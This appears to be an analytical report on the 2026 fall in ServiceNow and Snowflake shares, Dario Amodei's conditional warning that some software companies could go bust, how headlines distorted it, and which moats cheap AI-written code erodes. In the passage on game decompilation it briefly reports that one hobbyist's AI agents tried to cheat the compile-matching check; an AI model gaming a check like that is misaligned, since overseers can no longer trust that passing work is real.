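If growth stays at 5% and *h* is 2.5%, the top of the fraction is $97.50 and the bottom is 1.10 − 1.05 × 0.975, or 0.07625. The company is then worth about $1,279, which is 36% less than $2,000, although its chance of failing within ten years is only about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

It may seem strange that such a small yearly risk takes away over a third of the value. The reason is that the risk builds up. Expected cash grows by 5% a year if the company survives, but the 2.5% chance of failure brings that down to about 2.4%, so this case is nearly the same as the one in which growth falls to 2%. Mixing the two gives the same sort of result:

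| Growth | Yearly chance of failure | Chance of failing within ten years | Value | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | $2,000 | – |
| 2% | None | None | $1,250 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 22% | $1,279 | 36% |
| 3.5% | 1.25% | 12% | $1,267 | 37% |

Nobody can work out the chance of bankruptcy from the share price alone. ServiceNow's shares fell 39%, but investors may have thought the company would never fail and would just grow more slowly.

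The model assumes that growth stays constant forever, but ServiceNow and Snowflake were growing by more than 20% a year and will have to slow down at some point. (The formula does not work if growth is higher than the discount rate.) Companies also rarely fail as suddenly as the model assumes. A software company in trouble would probably shrink for years, and a competitor might buy it before the shareholders lost everything. The model also leaves out debt and managers' ability to respond by changing prices or products, which was the condition Amodei attached to his warning. Finally, it assumes that investors calculate calmly, which they probably did not do on 3 February.

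### Causes other than AI

High starting prices made both shares vulnerable. ServiceNow was worth about $134.6 billion on 28 January, according to AlphaStreet (2026). That was 29 times its 2025 free cash flow and 77 times its profit. Its forecasts implied free cash flow of roughly $5.8 billion in 2026. Under the simple model with a 10% discount rate, free cash flow would have to grow about 5.7% a year for ever to justify that price. Counting the roughly $2 billion of shares it gives staff each year as a cost raises the required growth to over 7%.

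The more growth investors expect, the further a share price falls when they lose a little confidence. In the model, cutting growth from 7% to 6% lowers the value by 25%, while cutting it from 3% to 2% lowers it by only 12.5%. This helps to explain why ServiceNow fell so sharply on reports that would have been excellent at most companies. Fortune (2026) noted in January that ServiceNow's price-to-profit ratio was more than twice Salesforce's, and that its shares had already fallen 40% in a year. Snowflake had dropped about 22% between its November peak and New Year. Much of the decline in both shares therefore came before Claude Cowork.

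ServiceNow's own forecasts partly explain why investors lost confidence when they did, which a high price doesn't. The model gives a 17% fall, like the one in April, if growth drops from 5% to 4%. Investors who saw contract growth slow by almost three points in a quarter could have lowered their growth assumptions by that much without thinking about AI. They could also have reacted more strongly because of AI, if they took the slowdown as the first sign of something permanent, and the share price would look the same in either case.

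Acquisitions made ServiceNow's results harder to interpret. The company cut its forecast for free cash flow in 2026 from 36% of revenue to 35%. Buying Armis lowered the forecast by two percentage points, so it would have risen otherwise. ServiceNow expected margins to return to their earlier path in 2027. If that is right, the effect is temporary and would justify only a small fall in the share price. Some investors may have worried more about why a company so confident in its organic growth had bought three others in five months. Snowflake's $600 million purchase of Observe was a much smaller distraction.

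Higher interest rates may have contributed to the fall in ServiceNow's shares, because they hurt companies more when their profits lie far in the future, but they can't have been the main cause. Rates feed into the discount rate, and in the model, raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% lowers the value by 17%, exactly as much as taking a point off growth. For rates alone to cut ServiceNow's price by 39%, the discount rate would have had to rise by more than three points. A rise that large would have hurt nearly every company, but the S&P 500 lost only 4.6% in the first quarter.

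Snowflake is the better test of how much AI mattered, because few of the other explanations fit. It had made no large acquisition, its February forecast beat estimates, and its customers were spending more. It was losing money, though, and its shares were expensive and fell one day over tariffs. Fear of AI is the most likely cause of the biggest known single drop in these months, 12% on 9 April, which came when there was a good deal of news from Anthropic and none from Snowflake itself.

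## 5 May 2026: what Amodei and Dimon said

Amodei gave his warning at an Anthropic product launch called The Briefing: Financial Services. Anthropic invited banks, insurers and investment firms to the event in Lower Manhattan and also streamed it live. Andrew Ross Sorkin, a business journalist at CNBC and The New York Times, interviewed Amodei and Dimon together. The two had never shared a stage before, according to *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

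Anthropic launched ten AI agents for financial work that day. According to Reuters, a slide later in the programme read "Coding has changed forever. Finance is next."

### The ten agents

Most of the agents do work that junior bankers, accountants and compliance staff do now. Tauschek and Lang list them in *Anthropic's "The Briefing: Financial Services" Event Was Different in the Best Way*, written for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group. One builds pitchbooks, the slide decks a bank uses to win a client's business, and another builds financial models. Others research markets, review valuations, reconcile the general ledger, close the books at month-end, audit statements and run "know your customer" checks on who a bank's clients are. The last two handle insurance claims and credit memos, which set out the case for making a loan.

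Each agent is a template, much like January's Cowork plug-ins, but with subagents that handle parts of the job. The bank adapts the template to its own risk policies and approval procedures. An analyst can run the agent in Cowork or Claude Code, or the bank can let Anthropic host it. Nicholas Lin, who runs Anthropic's financial products, said in Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* that the aim was to get customers started in days instead of months.

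In February, investors sold shares in financial-data companies because they feared Claude would replace those companies' products. By May, several of the companies were supplying Claude with data. Moody's put its platform inside Claude as an app, with credit ratings and risk data on more than 600 million companies. Experian joined a list of data sources that already included S&P Capital IQ and the London Stock Exchange Group. A bank presumably still has to pay Moody's for the data, but its analysts can now see it without opening a Moody's product. IT Brief UK noted that the same could happen with Figma, Canva and Asana, which Claude can open from its own chat window.

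The evidence that finance was "next" was fairly good but incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind the agents, scored 64.4% on the Finance Agent test from the evaluation company Vals AI, up from 60.7% for Opus 4.6 in February. Peter Zaffino, chief executive of the insurer AIG, said Claude was 88% as accurate as a human expert on insurance claims before any adaptation. Lisa Crofoot, who manages research products at Anthropic, estimated that finance was six months to a year behind coding. Lori Beer, JPMorgan's chief information officer, said the technology could already do more than organisations could absorb. If she is right, large customers will change their software more slowly than the models improve.

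### Amodei's five claims

Sorkin asked what would happen to software companies as AI grew. PYMNTS published the fullest account of Amodei's reply, and Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO: Firms Could 'Go Bust' Without AI Integration* adds some of his wording. He made five separate claims:

1. Cheaper code will enlarge the software industry. AI lowers the cost of writing software, so there will be more of it, and Amodei expected the industry to grow overall.
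2. Complex code is ceasing to be a moat. If a company's protection is that others can't write what it has written, "I think that's going away".
3. Companies of any significant size have other moats and will have to rely on them. New moats may also appear "that we can't conceive of yet".
4. Nobody knows how today's incumbents will do as a group. Amodei called this "more indeterminate" than the growth of the industry, because the new software might come from them or from new companies.
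5. Individual companies could lose market value, go bankrupt or "completely go bust", but "it depends on the response". Some incumbents will notice which moats are disappearing, change course and do better than before. Others will not pay attention, and will have "a really bad time".

More software does not necessarily mean a larger industry, because an industry's revenue is price multiplied by quantity. If cheap code cut the average price of software by 80%, customers would have to use five times as much to keep total spending level. At the same event, Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power cheaper. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he applied it to jobs. His forecast for software depends on a similar but stronger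 effect, because use has to rise enough to more than offset the fall in price.

In January he had gone further, saying that software would become "cheap, maybe essentially free", according to NewsX. If the price were near zero, no increase in use would make up for the lost revenue. Sellers would have to charge for something other than the code, such as running the software, supporting it or taking responsibility when it fails.

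The claim that made the news, about individual companies, is hard to test. In the published quotations, Amodei names no company, sets no date and gives no probability. The claim also depends on how well a company responds, which makes it harder to test because anyone can decide afterwards that a bankrupt company responded badly or a surviving one responded well. It only becomes a prediction if someone describes a good response in advance, and in May Amodei described one only in outline.

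### What the headline writers changed

Several outlets quoted the conditions in their articles but dropped or altered them in their headlines:

| Outlet | Headline wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Finance | Some software companies "will 'completely go bust'" | "Very possible" became "will", and the condition disappeared |
| Business Chief | Firms could go bust "Without AI Integration" | Responding to lost moats became adding AI |
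| InsurTech Digital | "Insurance Firms to Go Bust Without AI Integration" | Software companies became insurers |
| Oninvest | AI could "completely bankrupt" some market leaders | The quotation marks enclose words he did not use |

Yahoo Finance's "will" is too strong, though Amodei did say flatly that some companies would have a bad time. The article itself restores the condition. InsurTech Digital's *Anthropic: Insurance Firms to Go Bust Without AI Integration* starts from a claim about insurtech companies, which sell technology to insurers, so its text does not support its headline. The Oninvest wording, in Fahrutdinov's *Anthropic chief: AI could 'completely bankrupt' some software market leaders*, is an error from translating the article from English into another language and back.

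Business Chief's change matters most because it still sounds reasonable. A company could add an AI assistant to its product and still rely on its code being hard to write, which is the mistake Amodei described. The advice to "integrate AI" is also advice to buy something Anthropic sells.

None of these outlets quotes Amodei as calling AI an "existential risk" to software companies. Reuters put both outcomes in one sentence, with companies that confront AI doing better than ever while others may fail.

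Howley (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon Isn't Sure How Consumer AI Will Play Out*, wrote that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen 80-fold in the previous quarter, but it had slightly more than tripled. The "80x" figure is an annualised growth rate, since revenue that triples four quarters in a row grows 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Amodei later said that growth would not continue at that rate.

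While discussing jobs on stage, Amodei complained that people on Twitter "only clip the part where you say the most salacious thing". Lichtenberg (2026) reported the remark in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber 'freakout' is warranted*. The complaint is also fair when applied to the software headlines, but Amodei had listed three outcomes from least to most severe, ending with "completely go bust", and should have expected people to repeat that phrase.

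Business Chief wrote that ServiceNow's stock was "currently down 39%" without adding that this was the fall since January, so a reader could mistake it for the market's reaction to Amodei. Even the price changes of 5 and 6 May would be a poor measure of that reaction. Anthropic launched its agents and announced its data partnerships on the same day, and ServiceNow announced an AI agent of its own. Any of this news could have lowered ServiceNow's shares, and Moody's shares could have risen because of its deal with Anthropic.

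### What Dimon said

Sorkin put the question about software companies to Dimon first, but the press did not report Dimon's answer. The reported warning is Amodei's alone, and the coverage does not show whether Dimon agreed with it.

Dimon said that he had tried Claude Code over the weekend, asking about topics such as asset swaps, investment-grade debt and the gap between buying and selling prices for US government bonds. In 20 minutes, he said, it built him what he called a huge dashboard, with the research behind it, and he found it "very accurate about what I wanted".

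This is a good example of a customer making his own software, since Dimon runs a bank and is not a programmer. It is weak evidence that JPMorgan needs fewer software subscriptions, because Dimon was the only user and judge of the result, and he did not say that it had replaced anything. A dashboard that a trading desk relied on would need access controls, someone to fix it when a data source changed, and live prices, which the bank would still have to buy.

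He also said that AI was so powerful that "it's worth the trillion-dollar investment", according to Tauschek and Lang, who took this as a defence of the industry's spending on computing. The remark concerns whether the companies building AI will recoup their investment. They could do so by putting software companies out of business or by selling them models that improve their products.

Dimon's most useful comment for a software seller was that the bank treats business technology as an investment and buys whatever makes it better off, "whether it's hardware, software, or machine learning, or sales people". On that view, a subscription has to compete with an AI agent or a new employee for the same money, though we can't tell from his comment which will win.

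The rest of the conversation was mostly about other subjects. Both men called cyberattacks a serious risk, and neither would predict how much unemployment AI would cause.

### What Amodei said in June and November

Amodei gave a longer and more careful answer in June, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him how much traditional software AI would replace, and how fast. The transcript of the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), shows that he never estimated the speed. He began by saying that no one knew, and that anyone who did could make a fortune in the stock market.

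He repeated that the ability to write complex software was "going away" as a moat. This time he named others that could last: customer relationships, know-how and specialised knowledge of a field. He advised software companies to list their moats, accept that some will disappear, and rely on those that remain or are emerging. This is more specific than "it depends on the response", but still too vague to predict which companies will survive.

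He also guessed that the software industry would get "larger, not smaller", with "some big losers", and said some incumbents "may even go out of business if they don't adapt in the right way". To explain how an industry can grow while its established companies struggle, he imagined the possibilities of AI growing tenfold while the incumbent industry grows 1.5-fold.

An invented example makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose ten incumbents now earn $10 each and make up the whole industry:

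| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | $100 | $1,000 |
| The ten incumbents together | $100 | $150 |
| Two incumbents that fail | $20 | $0 |
| The eight that survive | $80 | $150 |
| Incumbents' share of the industry | 100% | 15% |

The industry grows tenfold and the incumbents' combined revenue rises by half, but two of the incumbents go bankrupt. The survivors almost double their revenue. All five of Amodei's claims can therefore be true together.

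Their shareholders might be less pleased. Growing by a factor of 1.5 over five years would mean growing about 8% a year, less than half as fast as ServiceNow and Snowflake were growing when Amodei spoke. He offered the figures as an illustration and did not say how long the growth would take.

His answer in June was slightly more favorable to incumbents than his answer in May. In May he said he didn't know what would happen to them as a group, but in June he thought it would be "very easy" for them to grow, just more slowly than everything around them.

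Bloomberg had broadcast a shorter cut a week earlier, transcribed in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). The editors joined parts of two answers into one. They kept the mention of bankruptcies, the condition about adapting and the phrase "big losers", but cut the advice to list one's moats and the examples of moats that might last.

Amodei and Dimon spoke in public again on 13 November at JPMorgan's headquarters, as part of Anthropic's investor roadshow before its public share sale. Neither *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) nor *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (AFP, in The Standard) mentions any remark about the fate of software companies. Amodei told investors that AI "isn't just one market", and that fields such as scientific research would become much larger for Anthropic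 than coding.

Dimon asked what regulated companies should do before giving AI agents access to sensitive information. Amodei replied that safety, rather than ability, now limits the use of agents, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic, a días de salir a bolsa* (2026). That limit gives established software companies some time, because banks already trust them with such information.

### Both men's interests

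Anthropic both supplies software companies and competes with them. It signed its agreement with Snowflake in December 2025 and announced a partnership with ServiceNow in January 2026. Technology companies are its largest group of business customers by revenue, followed by financial firms. The day before the briefing, Anthropic announced a joint venture with Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman to build Claude into the operations of mid-sized companies. The Wall Street Journal put the venture's funding at $1.5 billion. Mid-sized companies also buy SaaS, and they may need less of it if Anthropic's engineers build software to fit their needs. Anthropic has said it wants to improve its customers' results, not replace its customers.

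Amodei could therefore gain from the warning in more than one way. A software company that fears for its future may buy more from Anthropic. The banks and insurers in the audience rent a lot of software, so they would welcome lower prices. Investors may pay more for Anthropic's shares if they expect it to take over some of the software industry's revenue. Axios reported in May that Anthropic would probably go public in the autumn.

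That last interest had grown by November. Ghaffary and Forgash reported from Anthropic's filings that its commitments, mostly for computing power and chips, had reached nearly $901 billion. About $71 billion of that was due in the year to September 2027, when its revenue was running at $81 billion a year. A company with commitments that large needs investors to believe it will keep finding new customers, or new things to sell to existing ones.

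JPMorgan is an Anthropic customer, and its staff use Claude Code well beyond the software teams, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Plans IPO Live Stream With Amodei, JPMorgan CEO Dimon*. It is also one of 22 banks working on Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the company's first public share sale. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley lead the offering, while JPMorgan runs the sale to individual investors in the United States. Gould and Ghaffary reported that appointment in late October, almost six months after the briefing, in *JPMorgan to lead US retail offering in Anthropic's potential record IPO*. When Dimon praised Anthropic in May, it was his bank's supplier and a potential IPO client, and it had become a client by the time he interviewed Amodei in November.

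A customer also wants low prices, which creates an opposing incentive. In July, Dimon said that companies could see their AI costs rising quickly and that his bank negotiated with its suppliers "all the time", according to Econdash's *Jamie Dimon says businesses are already getting smarter about AI spending*.

These interests are a reason to check what Amodei said, but they don't make it false. His own staff built Cowork using AI, so he is unusually well placed to know what it costs to write software that way, though not to judge how firmly a bank is tied to ServiceNow. He also said that incumbents have other moats, that some will do better than before, and that he can't say what will happen to them as a group, all of which make a poor sales pitch. Frightening software companies could also hurt his business, because many of them are his customers and could buy their models from a rival.

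People with less to gain from selling AI had similar worries. Analysts at the bank UBS wrote in April that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI threatened business-software companies, according to PYMNTS. The software companies' executives hold shares in the businesses they are defending, so disqualifying speakers for having a stake would rule them out too.

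## Which protections cheap code removes and which it leaves

Amodei based his warning on complex software becoming cheap to write, but he conceded that companies have other moats. A company's risk depends on how much the difficulty of writing its software protected it, and on whether AI also weakens its other moats.

### Code that is hard to write

In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, released free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat Pro. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, reports that Thomas wrote them with Claude Opus 5.5 and promised to match all of Adobe's core features within a month. The technology site 404 Media reported, also in October, that AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products mostly worked. The reviewer in Engadget's *AI software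 clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* could use the Photoshop imitation at once because its menus and controls nearly matched the original.

Users reported that it deleted images and merged layers at random, and it couldn't open Photoshop's own files. Leong doubted that AI could quickly reproduce the colour accuracy, plug-ins and stability that a creative agency needs. Adobe also holds thousands of patents, which cheap code doesn't weaken.

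AI is better suited to copying a program than to writing most business software, because the original shows what the copy should do. The clearest case is video games, where hobbyists rebuild a game's source code until it compiles to the same machine code as the original, so a computer can check every attempt. Early in 2026, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 still left a lot of cleanup and cost too much for what they produced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are much better and generally cheaper, though one hobbyist's agents tried to cheat the check.

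A company that wants to replace ServiceNow usually has no such answer key, because nobody has written down what the old software does in every unusual case. Juan Orlandini, chief technology officer of the IT firm Insight Enterprises, said in IT Brew's *Some IT pros don't need SaaS vendors* (2026) that sellers have built up decades of rules for particular industries, along with private sets of tests that AI models can't use.

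Agents can still write a lot from scratch. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Activant cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 could handle coding jobs of about 12 hours, long enough to build a web application with logins and a database. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

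Writing a program is only part of its cost. Suppose a program costs $1 million over its life, $400,000 to write and $600,000 to maintain, in line with Activant's estimate of maintenance:

- If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90%, the total falls to $640,000.
- If AI also halves the cost of maintenance, the total falls to $340,000.

So the saving depends heavily on whether AI can maintain software for years, and code that agents wrote in 2026 is too new to show whether it can. One critic quoted by Engadget expected the Photoshop imitation to become unmaintainable within months.

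Sellers save on coding too. Activant rightly argues that if coding becomes ten times cheaper, a SaaS company can pass the saving on to all its customers, while hundreds of companies that build their own versions each pay separately. But the saving gives the seller limited room to cut prices. ServiceNow spends 22% of its revenue on research and development, so even if that cost vanished, it could cut prices by only 22% before its profit fell. A customer that writes its own program also stops contributing to the 33% of revenue that ServiceNow spends on sales and marketing.

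Security favours software sellers for now. Activant points out that Claude Mythos could exploit 72% of a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers with models like that will quickly find the holes in a home-made program. The owner can use the same models to look for them first, but somebody has to keep doing that work.

New competitors are probably a bigger consequence of cheap code than customers writing their own software. Activant classified the American and European start-ups that raised more than $1 million in a first ("seed") round in 2025. Only 27% were trying to compete directly with an established software company, but Activant judged that 93% threatened one in some way. One of them, Console, aims to resolve 50% to 70% of IT support requests before anyone creates a ticket. ServiceNow would keep its customers but have fewer of their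 tickets to manage. Activant invests in start-ups and defines a threat loosely, so the 93% is best read as an upper limit.

### How many customers are writing their own software

Three surveys from 2026 covered this, and their results are less alike than they sound. The consulting firm McKinsey ran the largest, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). EY (2026), which sells advice on adopting AI, polled senior American executives. Retool, which sells tools for building internal software, surveyed its own customers and other builders (McKeon, *The build vs. buy shift*).

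| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels; this question only where the organisation regularly uses AI | Deciding against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents could build it in-house | 32% |
| EY | 534 US executives; this figure only where the organisation invests in AI | Deploying or piloting programmes to develop AI-built software for internal use | 87% |
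| McKeon | 817 Retool customers and builders | Replacing the functions of at least one SaaS tool with a custom build | 35% |

McKinsey's survey is the best of these, but it measures purchases that companies decided not to make. A company that skipped one small feature counts the same as one that turned down a whole product. Neither has necessarily cancelled anything, so the loss would show up as weaker new sales while renewals stayed high. The share reporting such decisions was 41% in technology companies and 36% in banks and other financial institutions, but only 19% in insurance and 17% in the public and social sector. The insurance figure comes from 40 people.

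EY's 87% includes pilots and doesn't show whether the new software replaced a purchase. In the same survey, 98% of respondents investing in AI reported a positive return, while in McKinsey's survey only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The two questions differ, but the gap is a reason to treat EY's figures with caution. Even among EY's respondents, 72% said that problems with in-house AI-built software were slowing their progress.

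Of the three figures, only Retool's 35% measures software that customers actually replaced, and it comes from people who had already chosen a tool for building their own software. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026) reported it as 35% of "enterprises", which the sample can't support. Retool also found that, among people who had put AI-built software into use, 72% had AI write separate pieces of code for larger projects and only 31% built complete applications by prompting.

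Named cases are rarer. In July, The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* described small companies that had replaced Salesforce with programs of their own. 李, in *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives details from that report. At least five companies with 20 to 70 staff had left Salesforce or its rival HubSpot within six months. These are the four it names:

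| Company | Staff | What it dropped | Old cost or saving | New running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management (property) | About 55 | Salesforce, Entrata, Yardi | Saves about $100,000 a year | About $3,600 a year |
| Seattle Seawolves (rugby) | 70 | Salesforce, AXS ticketing | Saves about $100,000 | Not given |
| Hank AI (medical software) | 24 | Salesforce | Paid $40,000 a year | About $500 a year, forecast |
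| Atonom (start-up) | 45 | Salesforce | Paid $40,000 a year | $1,200 a year, forecast |

The forecasts can't include much labor, since $500 a year pays for only ten hours of maintenance at $50 an hour. The Seawolves had four engineers work on their program for four months. If the engineers worked on it full-time and each cost $150,000 a year, their work cost $200,000, or two years' savings. EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* also credits the new software with raising the team's revenue by 25%, but a rugby team's revenue can rise for many reasons, and 李 reports the increase without saying what caused it.

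Greenleaf had been paying a full-time employee and an outside consultant to look after Salesforce while "only using a little piece of it", its partner Dave Codrea told The Information. Customers like this have the most to gain from leaving and the least to rebuild, but they are small. The four companies together save roughly $280,000 a year, and not all of that used to go to Salesforce. Salesforce's revenue is about $40 billion, so about 1,400 such groups of four would have to leave to cost it 1% of its revenue.

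The most important large case is the drug company Sanofi, which has about 75,000 employees and is cutting back on ServiceNow. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, aims to move to AI agents 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outsourcing firms now do, such as handling reports of broken equipment. He wants to save at least $10 million a year. Sanofi's staff build the agents with the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor, but the company also uses software from a start-up, Elementum, and keeps the data in Snowflake, so it is partly replacing one supplier with others. Frenehard said his own team had put up considerable resistance.

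Other large companies have mostly replaced small products or built tools they hadn't yet bought. TechTarget's *SaaSpocalypse?* describes an engineer at a Fortune 100 company who built a tool that finds waste in the company's cloud bills. The company might once have hired a SaaS provider to do this. The tool found $10,000 of savings on one account that cost $30,000 a month. According to IT Brew, the cybersecurity company Blumira dropped a product that paired up colleagues for coffee and built its own version.

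None of these reports describes a customer that replaced its software and then went back. That is mildly encouraging, but Hank AI and Atonom only gave up Salesforce in January, and old software tends to fail when the person who wrote it has moved on. PYMNTS reports that the research firm Gartner estimates AI agents put $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about a fifth of all company spending on SaaS. The estimate is not a forecast that customers will actually move the money.

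### Switching costs and integrations

Agents can reduce the work of switching to a new system by reading the old system's data, matching its fields to the new one's and rewriting the links to other programs. They can even reduce retraining, as Photoshop users found when the imitation had the same menus. They reduce the risk of switching less, because the company still has to run the two systems side by side, check that their results match and decide when to trust the new one.

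The 2026 evidence suggests that moving is still slow for anyone larger than Greenleaf. Engine, a business-travel company with about 1,000 staff, has used Salesforce for almost ten years. Demetri Salvaggio, an executive there, told The Information that leaving would take at least a year. This is partly because companies add custom code to Salesforce over time to track everything from product lists to promises made to customers. An investment bank's August survey of large companies, described by 赵 in *瑞银企业调研：AI支出依旧强劲*, included one that planned to move all its data from Microsoft's cloud to Google's. It expected moving the data alone to take at least a year, and it also had trouble with spreadsheets and reports that worked only with Microsoft's products.

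Integrations keep even unhappy customers from leaving. Shafqat Islam, president of the marketing-software company Optimizely, told IT Brew that he doesn't like using Salesforce but will never replace it: "we’re paying for it because it’s totally connected to all the other systems" (*Sticking with SaaS over AI—for now—is most realistic path, experts say*). An agent can rebuild any one of those connections fairly cheaply, but Islam's company would need to rebuild them all and have them working on the same day.

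A seller can lose money from lower switching costs without losing the customer. Suppose a rival offers an equivalent product for $600,000 a year, and moving to it would cost $900,000 once. Over three years, the move adds $300,000 a year to the rival's price, so the current seller can charge up to $900,000 before the customer gains by leaving. In general, where *p* is the rival's yearly price, *S* the cost of switching and *T* the number of years over which the customer spreads it:

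Highest price the seller can charge = *p* + *S* ÷ *T*

If agents cut the cost of moving to $300,000, the highest price falls to $700,000, which means 22% less revenue from a customer that renews every time. According to 李, some large companies were already shortening their contracts with software suppliers or demanding better terms, while increasing their budgets for Anthropic and other AI companies. Those customers need only a believable threat to leave, and cheap code makes the threat more believable even if they never write any.

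Lower switching costs also help established sellers take customers from each other, so ServiceNow would gain some business this way and lose some.

### Systems of record and data

In April, analysts at the bank UBS wrote that the established software companies most likely to be safe from AI were those that secure and manage corporate data, according to PYMNTS. This is more specific than anything Amodei said in May, and it fits Snowflake well, because its business is managing data. ServiceNow fits less well, because it keeps some important records but earns most of its money from the workflows around them.

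The argument for the UBS view is that AI makes code abundant, but an organisation still needs its systems of record, control over who can see them, and a history of who changed them. Agents make these more important, because an agent with access to the wrong file can act on it thousands of times before anyone notices.

In August, UBS analyst Karl Keirstead followed this up with a report on how companies, most of them large and outside the technology industry, were buying AI. They reportedly used Snowflake and its competitor Databricks as foundations for their agents. Some said that a language model couldn't directly replace Snowflake because it is bad at calculating over millions of data points, and that it made more sense to run Claude on top of Snowflake. But an agent could write its queries for a cheaper database instead. Their argument therefore shows that customers still need a data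 platform, but not that they need Snowflake at its current price.

The same interviews contain some counterexamples. Some customers had chosen Redis or the free database Postgres over MongoDB for AI work. Others were trying to use AI to build their own substitute for the part of Palantir's software that models how a company's data fits together. UBS considered these early signs, not yet a trend.

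Some records are also easier to move than others. Activant gives the example of Splunk, which stores the logs that computers produce as they run. Customers have begun filtering their logs, keeping most of them in cheap storage and searching them with other companies' tools, which works because each log entry makes sense by itself. A half-finished sale in Salesforce is harder to move because it has a history, a list of people allowed to see it and steps still to come, all of which the new system has to get right. On this reasoning, a seller whose product only stores records is in more danger than one whose product also enforces rules about them.

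There is less evidence on how well the data a seller has built up protects it. Sanofi's case suggests that a customer with its own records in order may not need much of what ServiceNow has learned from other customers' records.

### Compliance, liability and sales reach

Agents can do the paperwork for a security approval, and Kovr.ai, a start-up on Activant's list, sells this service. But a company seeking approval still has to meet the requirements afterwards and satisfy an auditor. Among the executives EY surveyed, 33% named compliance and governance as an obstacle to in-house AI-built software, 32% named security, and 34% named "shadow IT", meaning software that employees set up without telling the IT department. A company can hardly show an auditor that such software is safe if it doesn't know the software exists. In Retool's survey, 60% of builders had set up software this way within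 the past year.

Liability also gives companies a reason to rent software rather than write it. When a rented program fails, the customer can make a claim against the seller, although SaaS contracts commonly cap compensation, often at around a year's fees. A company that wrote the program itself has no seller to claim against, and AI companies generally don't promise that the code their models write will work. A bank that leaks customers' data has to answer to its regulator whoever wrote the software.

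Mike Wehrs, chief operating officer of TieTechnology, suggested to IT Brew that buyers ask how bad it would be if the whole effort failed. If the answer is "really bad", he expects them to go back to SaaS. Blumira could lose its coffee program for a month without much harm, but a payroll program that failed on payday would do much more. The harm a failure would cause probably explains the pattern in the named cases better than the difficulty of the code does.

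Salesforce makes this argument. Its president, Srini Tallapragada, told investors in autumn 2025 that large customers had all tried building for themselves and found they couldn't get reliability and security that way, according to 李. He was defending his own product, and models have improved a lot since then.

Sales reach may protect established software companies less than it seems to. The large companies UBS interviewed in August rarely mentioned the big listed application companies as suppliers of AI. They more often named small start-ups that each solve one problem, such as CodeRabbit, which reviews code. These start-ups had sold to large companies without a sales force like ServiceNow's. But selling a narrow tool to one department is easier than selling a platform to a whole company, so these sales don't show that a start-up could win a contract worth $5 million a year.

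Anthropic can get past this moat more directly, since many large companies already pay for Claude. Activant compares this with Microsoft, which put its own browser on every Windows computer in the 1990s. By Activant's account, Microsoft defeated the rival browser Netscape in about eighteen months, although Microsoft's browser was no better.

### When staff work in the agent instead

A SaaS product can lose value even if its customer keeps it and every moat holds. For example, a salesperson might stop opening Salesforce and instead ask Claude which deals need attention, and Claude would look up the answer in Salesforce.

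Ahern, Zhang and Immerman (2026), in *From “System of Record” to “System of Intelligence”*, compare this with the history of Facebook. People once visited each other's profiles, and the network of friends was the valuable part. Then Facebook introduced the news feed, and the network became one of its many inputs. Ahern, Zhang and Immerman expect the customer database to become an input in the same way, with most of the new value going to the companies that build the layer above it. They don't expect Salesforce or HubSpot to disappear soon. All three work at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups.

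Salesforce has already joined in, announcing a joint project with Anthropic called "Claudeforce" in August. Sales staff can ask Claude for a customer's details or the state of a deal, as Capelouto (2026) reports in *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot*.

This could make it harder for the seller to keep prices high in several ways. Customers may need fewer seats. Staff who never see Salesforce won't object if their company replaces it, which removes much of the difficulty of switching. And the company that makes the agent can see which parts of the database customers use, which would help it build a replacement. Activant thinks such a replacement is possible because agents may work better with documents and other loosely organised data than with the tables of a customer database. No company has yet replaced Salesforce this way.

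GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, has a milder version of the problem. As coding agents spread, deployments (releases of new code) per user rose by 35% to 45%. GitLab charges by seat, so it earned little from the extra use and reported its slowest quarterly growth as a public company, according to Activant. Its existing customers were still spending 18% more than a year earlier.

Charging for use instead of seats would fix part of this, but the company would give up the income from idle seats. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren’t killing SaaS*, compares SaaS companies to gyms, whose best customers often pay for memberships they don't use.

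Activant cites a 2025 study that bears on whether AI reduces the number of people who need seats. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on working hours or hiring in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. That is reassuring about chatbots, but the study covers a period before agents such as Cowork, so it provides little evidence about them.

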